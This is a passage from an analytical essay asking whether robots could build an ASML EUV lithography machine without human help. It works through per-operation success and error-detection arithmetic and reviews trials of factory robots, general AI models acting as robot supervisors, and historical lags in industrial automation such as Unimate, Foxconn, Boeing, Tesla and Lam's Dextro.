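ASML takes about 22 weeks to build an EUV machine from roughly 100,000 parts. Suppose a robot crew has to do one operation per part, such as driving a bolt or seating a plug. If it works day and night for 22 weeks, it has a little over two minutes per operation, which is enough even for slow robots. Working without help is harder, because some of the operations will go wrong and the robots have to notice and fix their own mistakes, preferably before later parts cover them up.

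### How a robot learns a task

The companies attempting the hardest handling tasks all use robot foundation models, which they train in stages. They usually start with a network that has already learned from text and images. The roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American that such a network associates a teapot with water and with being filled before the network has learned any movement.

The developers then train it on recordings of robots at work. Each recording combines camera images, an instruction and the movements that followed. Training adjusts the network until its predicted movements come close to the recorded ones. Developers call the result a vision-language-action model.

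According to Rivière and Denain, Skild AI gets its broad training data from simulations of many kinds of robot, Generalist AI uses recordings of real robots, and 1X derives movements from a network that generates video. Broad training seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, and its broadly trained model did at least as well as single-task networks on nearly every task.

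To teach the model a new task, developers usually train it further on demonstrations that people give by remote control. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how the company's customers collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this process, a two-armed robot made by one customer, Almond, could remove the sharp edges from spacers that go into robots of the same design. Moving to a different robot body can also be quick. Parada reports that the smallest model in Google's Gemini Robotics 2 family needs a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot.

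Robot training data is scarce, however, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute, calls this the biggest constraint on robot models. Language models learn from billions of pages that people had already written, whereas every robot recording takes time on a real robot or in a detailed simulation. A training centre in Cixi, China, expects a little over 90 hours of useful training a day from its 40 robots, or just over two hours each, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

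General AI models may relieve the shortage. Google used one of its own, Gemini 4 Argon, to develop its newest robot model, according to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Argon builds a simulated copy of a real scene and generates thousands of variations for the robot to practise in. It also uses video to suggest why a robot failed, and tests possible fixes in simulation and on real robots. This automates part of the work that Physical Intelligence's customers do by hand.

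### What 100,000 operations add up to

If every step of a job has the same chance of success, and no step affects another, then:

chance that all steps succeed = (chance that one succeeds)ⁿ, where n is the number of steps

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time gets through ten steps without a mistake in 90% of attempts, a hundred steps in 37%, and a thousand steps in about one attempt in 23,000. So we can learn little from a flawless two-minute video about how a robot would perform on a job that lasts for weeks. Over 100,000 operations, even a robot with a 99.9% success rate would fail about 100 times, and its chance of never failing would be practically zero.

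Nobody builds complicated machines without mistakes, so the more useful number is how many mistakes remain after the robots have checked their work:

failures left = operations × failure rate × share of failures not caught and repaired

With a 99.9% success rate, and 99% of failures caught and repaired, an average of 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 failure per machine is left unrepaired. Some machines would have two or three, and about 37% (e⁻¹) would have none. The table shows what happens when either rate changes.

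| Success at the first attempt | Failures caught and repaired | Failures left on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Cutting the number of mistakes to a tenth helps exactly as much as cutting the share that go unnoticed to a tenth. Detection and repair therefore matter as much as success at the first attempt. Repair may also be easier to improve, because a robot can try more than once. If each attempt at a repair works 80% of the time, three attempts will fix more than 99% of the problems. But the robot won't attempt a repair unless it notices the failure.

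The final tests may still reveal a fault that the robots' own checks miss, as they would with a badly seated hose. One remaining fault might therefore delay the robots by weeks without stopping them from reaching the assembly milestone. Ten faults at once would be much harder to diagnose, because one can hide another or produce the same symptoms.

### Errors that go together

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but in a real machine they often wouldn't be. An average success rate of 99.9% could describe a robot that always succeeds at 99,900 operations and always fails at the remaining 100, perhaps because they involve sockets behind a panel that its arm can't reach around. Trying again wouldn't help, so the robot would need another method or another kind of arm.

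Checks can also fail for the same reason as the work. If a robot uses the same camera and software to insert a plug and to inspect it, misjudging the socket's position may also make a half-inserted plug look properly seated. Suppose the robots catch 99.9% of 90 ordinary failures, but only half of the other ten, which come from misread images. About five of the 100 failures would then go undetected, and the chance of a clean machine would fall from 37% to 0.6%. Tugging on the plug or testing it electrically would avoid much of this problem, because neither relies on the camera.

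Other errors come in batches. A worn gripper might leave 20 connectors loose in an afternoon. If undetected failures came only in batches of 20 and still averaged one per machine, 95% of machines would have none. This would make the assembly milestone easier to reach, since it requires only one working machine. A wrong tightness setting in the robots' instructions would be worse, because it would spoil every machine in the same way until someone corrected it.

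A failure can also make later failures more likely. A dropped bolt may jam a moving part, and metal dust from a stripped thread may settle under the next component. Stopping after a mistake to inspect the area would limit the damage, and robots can take all the time they need under the assembly milestone.

### Robots on working production lines

Warehouses provide the best evidence that robots can handle objects reliably. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks goods from storage and packs them into compartments at close to human speed. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that such robots succeed over 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. So robots may already have reached the success rate in the worked example, though only for a simple task in a place designed around them.

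Vulcan still depends on people, calling one when it can't handle an item. If it handled 99.9% of items itself, it would make about 100 calls in 100,000 picks. The calls show that the robot often notices when it is stuck, which is one of the abilities an independent crew needs. In such a crew, the call could go to another robot with a longer arm or a different gripper. Parada describes robots of different types working together on one task, and a new Google test that measures whether a model asks for help when it is uncertain.

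Robots in car factories are less reliable. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, has a humanoid robot that loads self-tapping nuts at an assembly station. Its success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in four months, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The robot reached 90% on two newer tasks, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding up empty parts bins.

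Human workers at the nut station succeed only about 99% of the time. ASML's technicians are probably more careful, but they surely still make many mistakes over 100,000 operations. Their finished machines work because they find and correct those mistakes. Robots may not need to be much more accurate than people if they become equally good at noticing their mistakes.

In November, Google reported a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Google's new model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands while a second model followed the workflow, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. Google did not disclose the number of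 attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line.

智东西 reports that Jeff Cardenas, who runs the robot's maker, Apptronik, said a few weeks of extra training had markedly improved the robot's performance, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. This is encouraging because robots in real factories have often shown weaknesses that did not show up in the laboratory. But a 4% failure rate would mean 4,000 failures in 100,000 operations.

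The most impressive figure comes from a trial of the G2, a robot that its maker uses for assembly, sorting and inspection. The company told Xinhua that a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without a single error. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, because a robot that occasionally fails can have a good day. The largest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, follows from:

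(1 − failure rate)²²⁸³ = 0.05

The highest failure rate consistent with an error-free shift, at 95% confidence, is about 0.13%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks. A robot with that failure rate would get through one such shift in 20 without an error, and would make about 130 mistakes in 100,000 operations. The real rate may be far lower, but it could be higher if the company ran several trials and publicised the best. To show with the same confidence that a robot fails less than once in 100,000 operations, the company would need about 300,000 tasks without an error. At the G2's pace, that would take one robot six weeks of continuous work, so the test wouldn't be very expensive.

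Some robots have worked for longer. According to Rivière and Denain, a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a 99.4% success rate. This is good evidence that software can keep a robot working for a day, but mistakes matter less in folding napkins than in building a scanner. A badly folded napkin doesn't affect the next one, whereas a loose cable in a scanner may end up underneath a mirror module.

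Stanford HAI reports that Figure AI's robot loaded more than 90,000 parts over 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina. That is close to the number of operations in a scanner. The robot ran for about 1,250 hours, or some 26 hours a week, and repeated much the same movement each time. The figures don't include its failures or how often people stepped in.

The table shows what share of its mistakes each robot would have to catch and repair to leave only one unrepaired mistake per 100,000 operations, if it did every operation as reliably as it did the task it was tested on.

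| Robot and task | Success rate | Failures in 100,000 operations | Share it would have to catch and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, sorting brackets | 96% | 4,000 | 99.975% |
| Xiaomi's robot, loading nuts | 98% | 2,000 | 99.95% |
| DYNA's robot, folding napkins | 99.4% | 600 | 99.8% |
| Warehouse robots, picking goods | 99% to 99.9% | 100 to 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% |
| G2, factory trial | At least 99.87%, at 95% confidence | Up to 130 | Up to 99.2% |

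Companies publish robots' success rates much more often than the number of failures the robots noticed and repaired, so it is hard to tell how close today's robots come to the figures in the last column.

All these robots do one job at one station. Lou Lingtong, whose company Aitu makes robots for garment factories, told Xinhua that humanoids can handle single processes well but can't yet run a whole production flow without people. He expects robots to start working together on several tasks at a larger scale between 2028 and 2030. Long shifts also wear out parts and overheat motors, though spare robots would largely solve that for a scanner crew.

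### How fast robots are improving

Xiaomi's robot cut its failure rate at loading nuts nearly fivefold in four months, from 9.8% to 2%. Reaching 0.1% will probably take longer than the eight or so months that pace implies, because a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts may take days to appear again, making it harder to reproduce and correct than a common one. The robot's success rate on two newer tasks was 90%, about where nut loading had been four months earlier, so Xiaomi apparently has to repeat much of the work for each new station.

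The range of things robots can do has grown faster than their reliability. In September 2025, Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, including the ones with the key and the peanut butter. He expected the easiest to take a month or two and the hardest a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months. Rivière and Denain report that it collected less than nine hours of demonstrations for most of these tasks. But the average success rate was about 52%, and at that rate a robot would complete a task five times in a row only about 4% of the time.

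Holson shortened his forecast for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He told Scientific American that the robot might still fail with a different table, different lighting or an unfamiliar sock, and that turning a successful demonstration into a product takes a long time, as it did with self-driving cars.

When Google released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, it did much better with simple grippers than with humanlike hands. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates with grippers of 74% for picking up and placing objects, 79% for sorting tools into sets, and 90% for precise insertion. With five-fingered hands, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Starting a thread without crossing it is harder than undoing one, which matters because building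 a scanner involves putting in about 40,000 bolts.

Google followed with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November and tested it on more than 200 tasks. Success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster, according to 智东西. These are relative increases, so a rise of 100% could mean going from 45% to 90%. Google also published results for individual tasks:

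| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Several of these tasks went from impossible to usually successful in one release, which is very fast progress. But these tasks can't be typical of all 200, because most of them improved far more than the overall figures did. It's also unclear whether the earlier model was Gemini Robotics 2. That model succeeded at a dustpan task 32% of the time in July, while the earlier model in the November comparison scored 0%. Either Google compared 2.5 with a different model, or it used a different task or robot. This makes it risky to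 calculate a rate of progress by combining the July and November results.

Google DeepMind's product page for Gemini Robotics 2.5 advertises "human-level dexterity". In July, Parada had still described this as something the team was working towards. The model's results with the trousers suggest that it has some way to go, since most adults can fold a pair every time. Even its perfect score with the tongs may not mean that it is almost perfectly reliable. If the score came from 20 attempts, for example, the true success rate could be as low as 86%.

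To reach the assembly milestone, many of these improvements must lead to success rates of 99% or more. The new model also adjusts the robot's movements during a task to avoid nearby hazards, which increased safe completion near obstacles by 33%. A robot would need this ability whenever it reached past finished optics.

### General AI models as supervisors

A robot crew could also use a general AI model to watch over the work, decide what to do after a failure and keep track of the whole build. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, tested how well such models control robots. The tests covered several generations of Anthropic's Claude and models from OpenAI and Google, none with special training for robotics.

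The models did badly when they had to choose every movement themselves. In simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, they received camera images and force readings and sent commands to a robot arm. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and some models completed none. They were also far too slow to keep legged robots balanced in real time. That would take about 83 commands a second, but the models managed less than one, so the researchers paused the simulation between commands.

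Overall scores rose quickly from one generation to the next. On a scale that combined different robots and ways of controlling them, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 and Mythos Preview 0.389. Much of the improvement came from supervision, in which a general model monitors a vision-language-action model and can overrule it. Older general models interfered so much that the robot model lost most of its performance. The best ones now reduce its performance only slightly and help with tasks it can't do alone. Berman and colleagues found that newer models are better at recognising when a proposed movement will fail, the skill robots need to catch their own mistakes.

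On simpler tests such as balancing a pendulum, most newer models were hardly better than older ones at the first attempt, but they improved much more on later attempts, after seeing what had gone wrong. Mythos Preview was an exception because many of its first attempts at the pendulum were also better. A supervisor that learns from a failed attempt would be valuable for repair, such as when a part doesn't fit, provided that the first attempt hasn't damaged the part.

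The models were still poor at remembering where things were, working out their own position and carrying out long plans without feedback. On 11 navigation tasks with a four-legged robot, the best score was 54 out of 100. A scanner crew could avoid some of these problems by keeping good records. ASML's technicians already update a logbook, and robots could add a photograph and a force reading for every operation. The supervisor could then look up what happened three weeks ago instead of having to remember it. Newer general models such as Gemini 4 Argon have come out since these tests, so the best models would probably score higher now.

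### Long tasks and unfamiliar ones

Stanford HAI reports very different results on two robotics benchmarks. On RLBench, a set of 18 short tasks such as stacking objects, the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time, up from about 48% in 2022. On BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers household activities that people said they wanted help with, the best team in a 2025 contest completed only 12.4% of the tasks. It scored 26% when unfinished tasks received partial credit.

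The lower figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, which is also a simulation, so the gap between the scores can't show how much harder the physical world is. The report's highlights describe this figure as success in "real household tasks" and contrast it with success in simulation, but the activities are real only in the sense that people do them at home.

Length could explain much of the gap. A chain of 19 steps, each with an 89.4% chance of success, would succeed about 12% of the time. The match is partly luck, because the BEHAVIOR-1K robots also have to move around a house and different teams entered the two tests. Still, it agrees with the arithmetic for the scanner, where robots that are quite good at short tasks become poor at long ones unless they recover from mistakes. The contest took place before the rapid progress of 2026, and today's models might well score higher.

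Many demonstrations also provide little evidence of transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that weren't in the training data. Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main obstacle to wider use, because most developers train and test a robot on one task in one setting. They found exceptions in laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never been in, and an earlier version tidied unfamiliar bedrooms after training on data from about 104 homes. Robots have since plugged in unfamiliar connectors too. But Holson estimates that each step towards handling more varied situations takes about ten times as much data.

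A scanner crew could manage with less transfer than a household robot because its workplace would be known in advance. The assembly milestone allows people to teach the robots before the build but not to help during it. If the 100,000 operations fall into 2,000 kinds, and each kind takes 200 five-minute demonstrations, recording them all would take about 33,000 hours. At €60 an hour, that would cost €2 million, or roughly 1% of the price of one EUV machine.

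Making the robots reliable would cost far more. Xiaomi's engineers spent four months raising the success rate of one task to 98%. If two engineers needed a year to bring each of the 2,000 kinds of task to 99.9%, this would take 4,000 person-years and cost roughly €400 million. ASML spent over €6 billion developing EUV, so it could afford this, but it would have little reason to. It would also have to repeat some of the work for a redesigned machine. Better transfer between tasks could greatly reduce the cost, because improvements on one connector or bolt would carry over to hundreds of others.

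Repairs are harder to prepare for than installation. The robots would install the same bolt on every machine, so people could demonstrate it beforehand. But bolts can seize, strip or break off in many ways, and nobody can demonstrate them all in every position. To reach 99% detection and repair, robots would have to handle situations that weren't in their training, and developers have tested this much less than success at the first attempt. The supply-chain milestone would create many more of these situations, and at the self-sustaining milestone no people would be left to demonstrate anything new.

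## How long earlier automation took

Robots in laboratories can now insert unfamiliar plugs, and one in a car factory loads nuts with 98% success. Factories have usually needed many more years to get from results like these to relying on a machine every day. Earlier cases give a rough idea of how long automation takes, measured from when a machine first does the real job to when doing it by machine has become ordinary. Both dates involve some judgement, so any of these lags could be off by five years.

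### Automation that spread

The first industrial robot arm, the Unimate, started work at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961. It lifted hot castings out of a machine, following a sequence stored on a magnetic drum. The job was unpleasant for people and never varied, so it suited a robot well. Even so, the arm's maker, Unimation, didn't make a profit until 1975, and robots did not become the usual way to weld car bodies until around 1980. People still do most of a car's final assembly, such as pulling wiring through the body and clipping in soft trim.

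In the mid-1950s, the food company General Mills built a machine that inserted components into circuit boards. Such machines were common by the mid-1970s. The components had wire legs, which the machine had to bend and push through holes. Around 1980, manufacturers began switching to surface-mount components, which sit on top of the board in a dab of solder paste. Suppliers deliver them on reels of tape, so each one arrives in a known position. When the solder melts, its surface tension pulls a slightly misplaced component into line, as the grooves of a kinematic coupling do with a heavy part. By the mid-1990s most new boards used these components, and a fast machine now places tens of thousands an hour. People still load the reels, fit awkward parts such as large connectors, and repair bad boards.

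Chip factories took longer to automate the movement of wafers. In the mid-1970s, IBM ran an experimental line in East Fishkill, New York, that moved wafers between steps automatically, but many factories kept using people and carts for another quarter century. They switched to automatic transport in the early 2000s, when wafers grew to 300 millimetres across and a full box of 25 weighed eight or nine kilograms. The industry agreed on a standard box and docking port, so the same overhead vehicle could serve tools from any manufacturer. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, reports that factories have now largely automated this transport but still need people to maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the building.

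In the early 1980s, the Japanese company FANUC opened a plant near Mount Fuji where robots fed metal into machine tools through the night, making parts for more robots, while people did most of the assembly by day. About twenty years later, FANUC said its robots could work unattended for up to 30 days and build about 50 robots a day. Thirty days is about a fifth of the 22 weeks a scanner takes, and the robots kept making the same few products.

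### Plans that fell short

In 2011 Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, had about 10,000 robots and planned to have a million within three years. By 2016 it had roughly 40,000, or 4% of the target. Press reports in 2014 said that its arms were accurate to 0.05 millimetres, while Apple's products needed 0.02. In the 2026 peg experiments, robots made up for a similar shortfall in accuracy by using touch to guide the peg in, but Foxconn's arms apparently couldn't do this. Engineers also struggled to make robots apply glue neatly and notice when a tiny screw was going in badly. Phones change every year, so even a robot cell that worked might soon need rebuilding.

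Boeing tried to automate fuselage assembly for its 777 airliner, which has around 60,000 fasteners in the fuselage. Mechanics had traditionally turned the fuselage sections to reach the fasteners. In the new system, which entered production in 2015, the sections stayed upright while robots worked in pairs, one drilling and inserting a rivet from outside and the other pressing against it from inside. The paired robots had trouble staying synchronized, the large thin panels didn't always hold their shape, and mechanics had to finish many of the jobs. In 2019 Boeing abandoned the system and went back to having people insert the fasteners, though it kept machines for drilling the holes.

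Tesla planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 but got there six months late, after removing some robots and conveyors and adding a line in a tent where people did much of the work. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, conceded in 2018 that "humans are underrated". One robot was meant to lay fibreglass mats on the battery pack, but it kept failing to pick up the fluffy material. Tesla eventually found that the mats made no noticeable difference to noise in the car, so it left them out.

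Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories, called Speedfactories, in Germany in 2016 and in the United States a year later. Each was meant to make about half a million pairs a year, but Adidas announced in 2019 that it would close both. The equipment was good at joining knitted uppers to foam soles but couldn't easily make other kinds of shoe, such as leather ones with rubber soles. The factories were also far from the Asian suppliers who had most of the materials and know-how. Adidas moved some of the technology to those suppliers.

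Foxconn, Boeing and Tesla all ran into parts or materials that didn't behave the same way every time. A robot following a fixed program can't adjust much when a panel sags or a mat clings to the gripper. ASML's technicians handle hoses, cables and seals all day, so such robots would have the same kind of trouble building a scanner.

### Self-driving taxis and delivery robots

Lee expects delay mainly because driverless vehicles have spread slowly. *Understanding AI (2026)*, an article in his newsletter, describes how confident the industry was a decade ago. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said the team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence. Ford announced in 2016 that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and the president of the taxi firm Lyft predicted that driverless cars would provide most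 of its rides within five years. By 2026 Waymo, as Google's project is now called, was operating in 11 cities, and nobody could yet buy a fully self-driving car.

Lee attributes the slow progress of self-driving cars to the difficulty of handling rare situations. In his debate with Cotra (Cotra and Lee), he says that Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier, but that nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. That step requires cutting failures by a factor of 100. A scanner crew similarly needs to go from about 99% to several more nines, through better work or better repairs.

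Driverless taxis are a good guide to how long the rarest failures can take to fix, but not to how long it would take robots to build a single scanner. A car at speed has a fraction of a second to react, and a mistake may kill someone, whereas a robot holding a hose can stop, take another photograph and think for ten minutes. Waymo also has to persuade city and state authorities and maintain its fleet, while a robot crew in a clean room would need only ASML's permission.

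Starship's wheeled robots deliver lunch at about four miles an hour. Lee saw them working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. Lee suspects this was because making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, people still had to maintain them, and profits were thin. He doesn't think any technical breakthrough was missing. Thin profits would hardly matter for the assembly milestone, where cost doesn't count, but they could delay the supply-chain milestone by many years, because thousands of small suppliers would each have to decide that robots were worth buying.

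### The lags side by side

| Case | First working demonstration | Routine use | Lag | Work people kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms | 1961 | Around 1980, for welding car bodies | About 20 years | Most of final assembly |
| Inserting components with wire legs | Mid-1950s | Mid-1970s | About 20 years | Odd-shaped parts, repairs |
| Placing surface-mount components | Around 1980 | Mid-1990s | About 15 years | Loading reels, large connectors, repairs |
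| Moving wafers | Mid-1970s | Early 2000s | About 25 years | Maintenance, parts supply, building services |
| FANUC's robots that help build robots | Early 1980s | Early 2000s, for long unattended runs | About 20 years | Maintenance and some assembly |
| Picking warehouse goods with learned vision | 2016 | Around 2025, in some warehouses | About 9 years | Items the robot can't handle |
| Driverless taxis | 2015 | Open to the public in one city in 2020, in 11 cities by 2026 | 5 years to the first city, over 11 to ordinary use | Cleaning, repairs, remote help |
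| Starship's delivery robots | By about 2019 | Not yet widespread | Over 6 years | Maintenance |
| Foxconn's million robots | 10,000 in use by 2011 | About 40,000 by 2016 | Target missed | Most phone assembly |
| Boeing's fuselage robots | Production use from 2015 | Dropped in 2019 | None | Inserting fasteners |
| Tesla's Model 3 line | 2017 | Partly removed in 2018 | None | Much of final assembly |
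| Adidas's Speedfactories | 2016 | Closed by 2020 | None | Tending machines, finishing shoes |

The lags in the older factory cases cluster around 20 years. These are famous examples rather than a random sample, so the number of successes and failures in the table can't be used to estimate the odds. The lags are probably more informative, but the table leaves out automation that spread quickly without anyone writing about it.

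Robots would reach the assembly milestone by building one scanner, however slowly, which would belong in the second column of the table, not the third. A lag of 20 years is therefore also the wrong length of time for this milestone. A better guide is how long inventors took to get from a serious start to a first working demonstration. George Devol applied for the patent behind the Unimate in 1954, seven years before the arm went to work. IBM began planning its automated wafer line around 1970 and had it running about five years later. Google started its car project in 2009 and gave a passenger a ride with no driver in 2015. These examples suggest five to seven years, but I picked only efforts that succeeded, and nobody has publicly started an effort to have robots build a scanner.

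The last column, however, shows that people kept some of the work in every case, even after several decades. The assembly milestone allows no human work during the build, so no case in the table has fully met its standard, although FANUC came close for a month at a time. This is partly because of money. If a person can refill a reel in a minute, the factory's owner has little reason to pay engineers to automate the task. Lee expects the pattern to continue, with specialised robots doing 95% to 99% of a job and a person doing the rest. He may well be right about ordinary factories, but someone who wanted to show that robots could build a scanner alone would have a reason to automate the last few percent.

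### Dextro, a robot that services chip-making tools

Lam Research, an American maker of chip equipment, introduced a maintenance robot called Dextro in December 2024. It is the closest existing case because it works on chip-making tools and its tasks resemble some of the work ASML's technicians do. Lam's etch tools carve patterns into wafers with reactive gas inside vacuum chambers. The chambers get dirty and some of their parts wear away, so they need regular servicing.

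Dextro is a robot arm on a cart. According to Oitzman (2024), in *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*, the cart docks with a tool and a factory engineer or technician then operates it remotely. The arm is a standard model that reaches 85 centimetres and lifts 5 kilograms, and it can change the tool at its wrist. It had three tasks at launch:

- installing and compressing parts that wear out, to control how the edge of the wafer is etched;
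- tightening the bolts that seal the vacuum;
- cleaning a layer of polymer off the chamber walls, for which a person would need heavy breathing equipment.

"Operated remotely" could mean that the operator steers the arm, or only starts a program and watches. Lam's emphasis on doing every job exactly the same way makes the second reading more likely. Either way, a person is in charge, so Dextro doesn't count towards any of the milestones.

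Lam claims "sub-micron precision" in its launch announcement, published by Semiconductor Digest. The arm alone can't be that precise, because its maker rates it as repeatable to 0.03 millimetres, which is at least 30 times coarser. The extra precision might come from the tool at the wrist measuring how far it has compressed a part, or from the part settling against a precise surface, as in the chain from an imprecise arm to a nanometre machine. Lam's claim that Dextro installs replacements for worn parts more than twice as accurately as people do is easier to believe.

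The announcement also gives a rare figure for human error, up to 5% when people tighten the vacuum bolts. At a 5% rate, a crew tightening a scanner's 40,000 bolts would get 2,000 wrong. ASML's technicians surely do better, or find the mistakes later. Still, the figure suggests that robots could become better than people at tightening bolts fairly early, at least for bolts they can reach.

Dextro gets far more practice than an assembly robot at ASML would. One robot can maintain up to 100 chambers if each needs a visit once a month. Each job takes up to half an hour, including docking, compared with one to two hours by hand, so 100 visits take about 50 hours. The robot can therefore repeat the same few movements up to 100 times a month, while ASML finishes only about five scanners in that time.

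Lam's robot, Dextro, has spread fairly quickly since its launch. At first it handled only Lam's Flex series of etch tools, which were still its focus in June 2025, according to Nimish's *First of Its Kind* (2025). Lam's chief executive, Timothy Archer, told investors that it covered six types of tool by the end of 2025 (MarketBeat, *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). By the end of March 2026 it covered eight, and Lam had also brought out a smaller version with ten times the computing power (MarketBeat, *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, 2026). On the next quarter's call, Archer said that the number of maintenance tasks Dextro could do had doubled since the start of the year (StatementDog, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). The robot had begun in factories that make flash memory and was moving into those that make DRAM, a computer's working memory.

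Archer also said that the rollout was still in its "very early stages". Lam has more than 100,000 chambers in customers' factories. If all of them suited Dextro and one robot could serve 100, Lam would need about 1,000 robots. These figures don't show how many robots Lam has already placed, or how often people have to step in.

Samsung's plans give some idea of the likely pace. A Samsung manager praised Dextro in the launch announcement, yet almost two years later the company is setting up its own robotics team to deal with the remaining handwork. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects planned maintenance to be the team's first target. According to 이, Samsung intends to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, evaluate the technology in 2027 and start using the robots in 2028. Even if it keeps to this schedule, one of the world's largest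 chipmakers will only start using these robots about four years after Dextro appeared.

Equipment makers say much less about robots that build their machines than about robots that service them. Lam opened automated warehouses in 2025, and ZEISS mentions robotic assistance in adjusting its optics. Machine-tool makers have automated more, but mainly the cutting of parts. Yamazaki Mazak opened a plant in Japan in 1981 that machined parts overnight with almost nobody present, but people still assembled the machines. Servicing may be a better place to start than assembly, because an out-of-service chamber costs a chipmaker money every hour and the same model is installed in hundreds of places.

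### What went with success

High volume helped in all the older successes because it spread the cost of engineering over many repetitions. But Foxconn and Tesla had enormous volumes too. High volume seems to give a company a reason to automate without making the task easier.

The successes differ more clearly from the failures in whether the product was redesigned. Surface-mount components have no legs to bend, and the standard wafer box has the same handles and docking points in every factory. Tesla solved its mat problem by removing the mat. Boeing, by contrast, was using new robots on an aircraft it had designed in the early 1990s for people to rivet.

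Controlled surroundings also make automation easier. A vehicle carrying wafers through a chip factory runs on a rail where nothing else can get in its way, while a driverless taxi shares the road with cyclists, roadworks and fire engines. Boeing and Tesla controlled their buildings but not their parts, and the parts turned out to matter more.

Scanners are built in suitable surroundings but in small numbers, and their design is less settled. The assembly milestone still allows people to design the machine, so they could give holes wider bevels, put stiff guides on the ends of cables, mark sockets for cameras and leave room for an arm to reach every bolt. These changes are not very exotic, but changing thousands of parts that already work would be expensive and risky. ASML plans to put its NXE and High-NA machines on a common platform early in the next decade, which would be a natural time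 to make some of the changes. If ASML designs that platform only for assembly by hand, the next good opportunity might not come for many years.

### Whether the old lags apply to robots that learn

Cotra argues in Cotra and Lee that the remaining physical tasks may not have to be automated one at a time. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, using a special method for each. Developers then trained language models on very broad data, and coding, conversation and essay writing all became possible at around the same time. Cotra expects a similar pattern for physical tasks. Once robots have learned from a broad enough range of work, she expects them to attempt a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

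Some recent evidence supports this. Understanding AI reports that in August 2026 Generalist AI announced a model that could learn a new task from a single human demonstration. Skild AI soon announced one that could learn tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. If a scanner involves 2,000 kinds of operation, recording one five-minute demonstration of each would take about 167 hours, compared with 33,000 hours for 200 demonstrations of each. A robot that has completed a task after one demonstration may still fail one time in five, but needing fewer demonstrations lowers the cost of teaching robots new tasks, which kept them out of low-volume factories.

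Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who doubts that humanoids will soon be dexterous, wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. Roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins accept that robots that learn are a real breakthrough, but compare the mood in their field to the mood around self-driving cars in 2015. Understanding AI adds that ordinary automation already does most of the tasks that justify a great deal of effort on one job. This leaves learning robots with the varied work, where they are weakest. In May 2026, a learning robot fetching boxes in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse took about 40 seconds per box, although its maker says newer versions are twice as fast. It also needed five minutes of training for every new product.

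Much of the delay is also unrelated to learning. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, found that some of its robots fell over when they crouched, but only after they had been in use for a while. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching pulled a cable loose. Running more robots at once doesn't reveal such a fault much sooner, because each robot has to age before it fails.

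The disagreement comes down to how much of the old lag was the time people spent programming and adapting robots to each task, since that is the part learning can shorten:

new lag = teaching time ÷ speed-up + everything else

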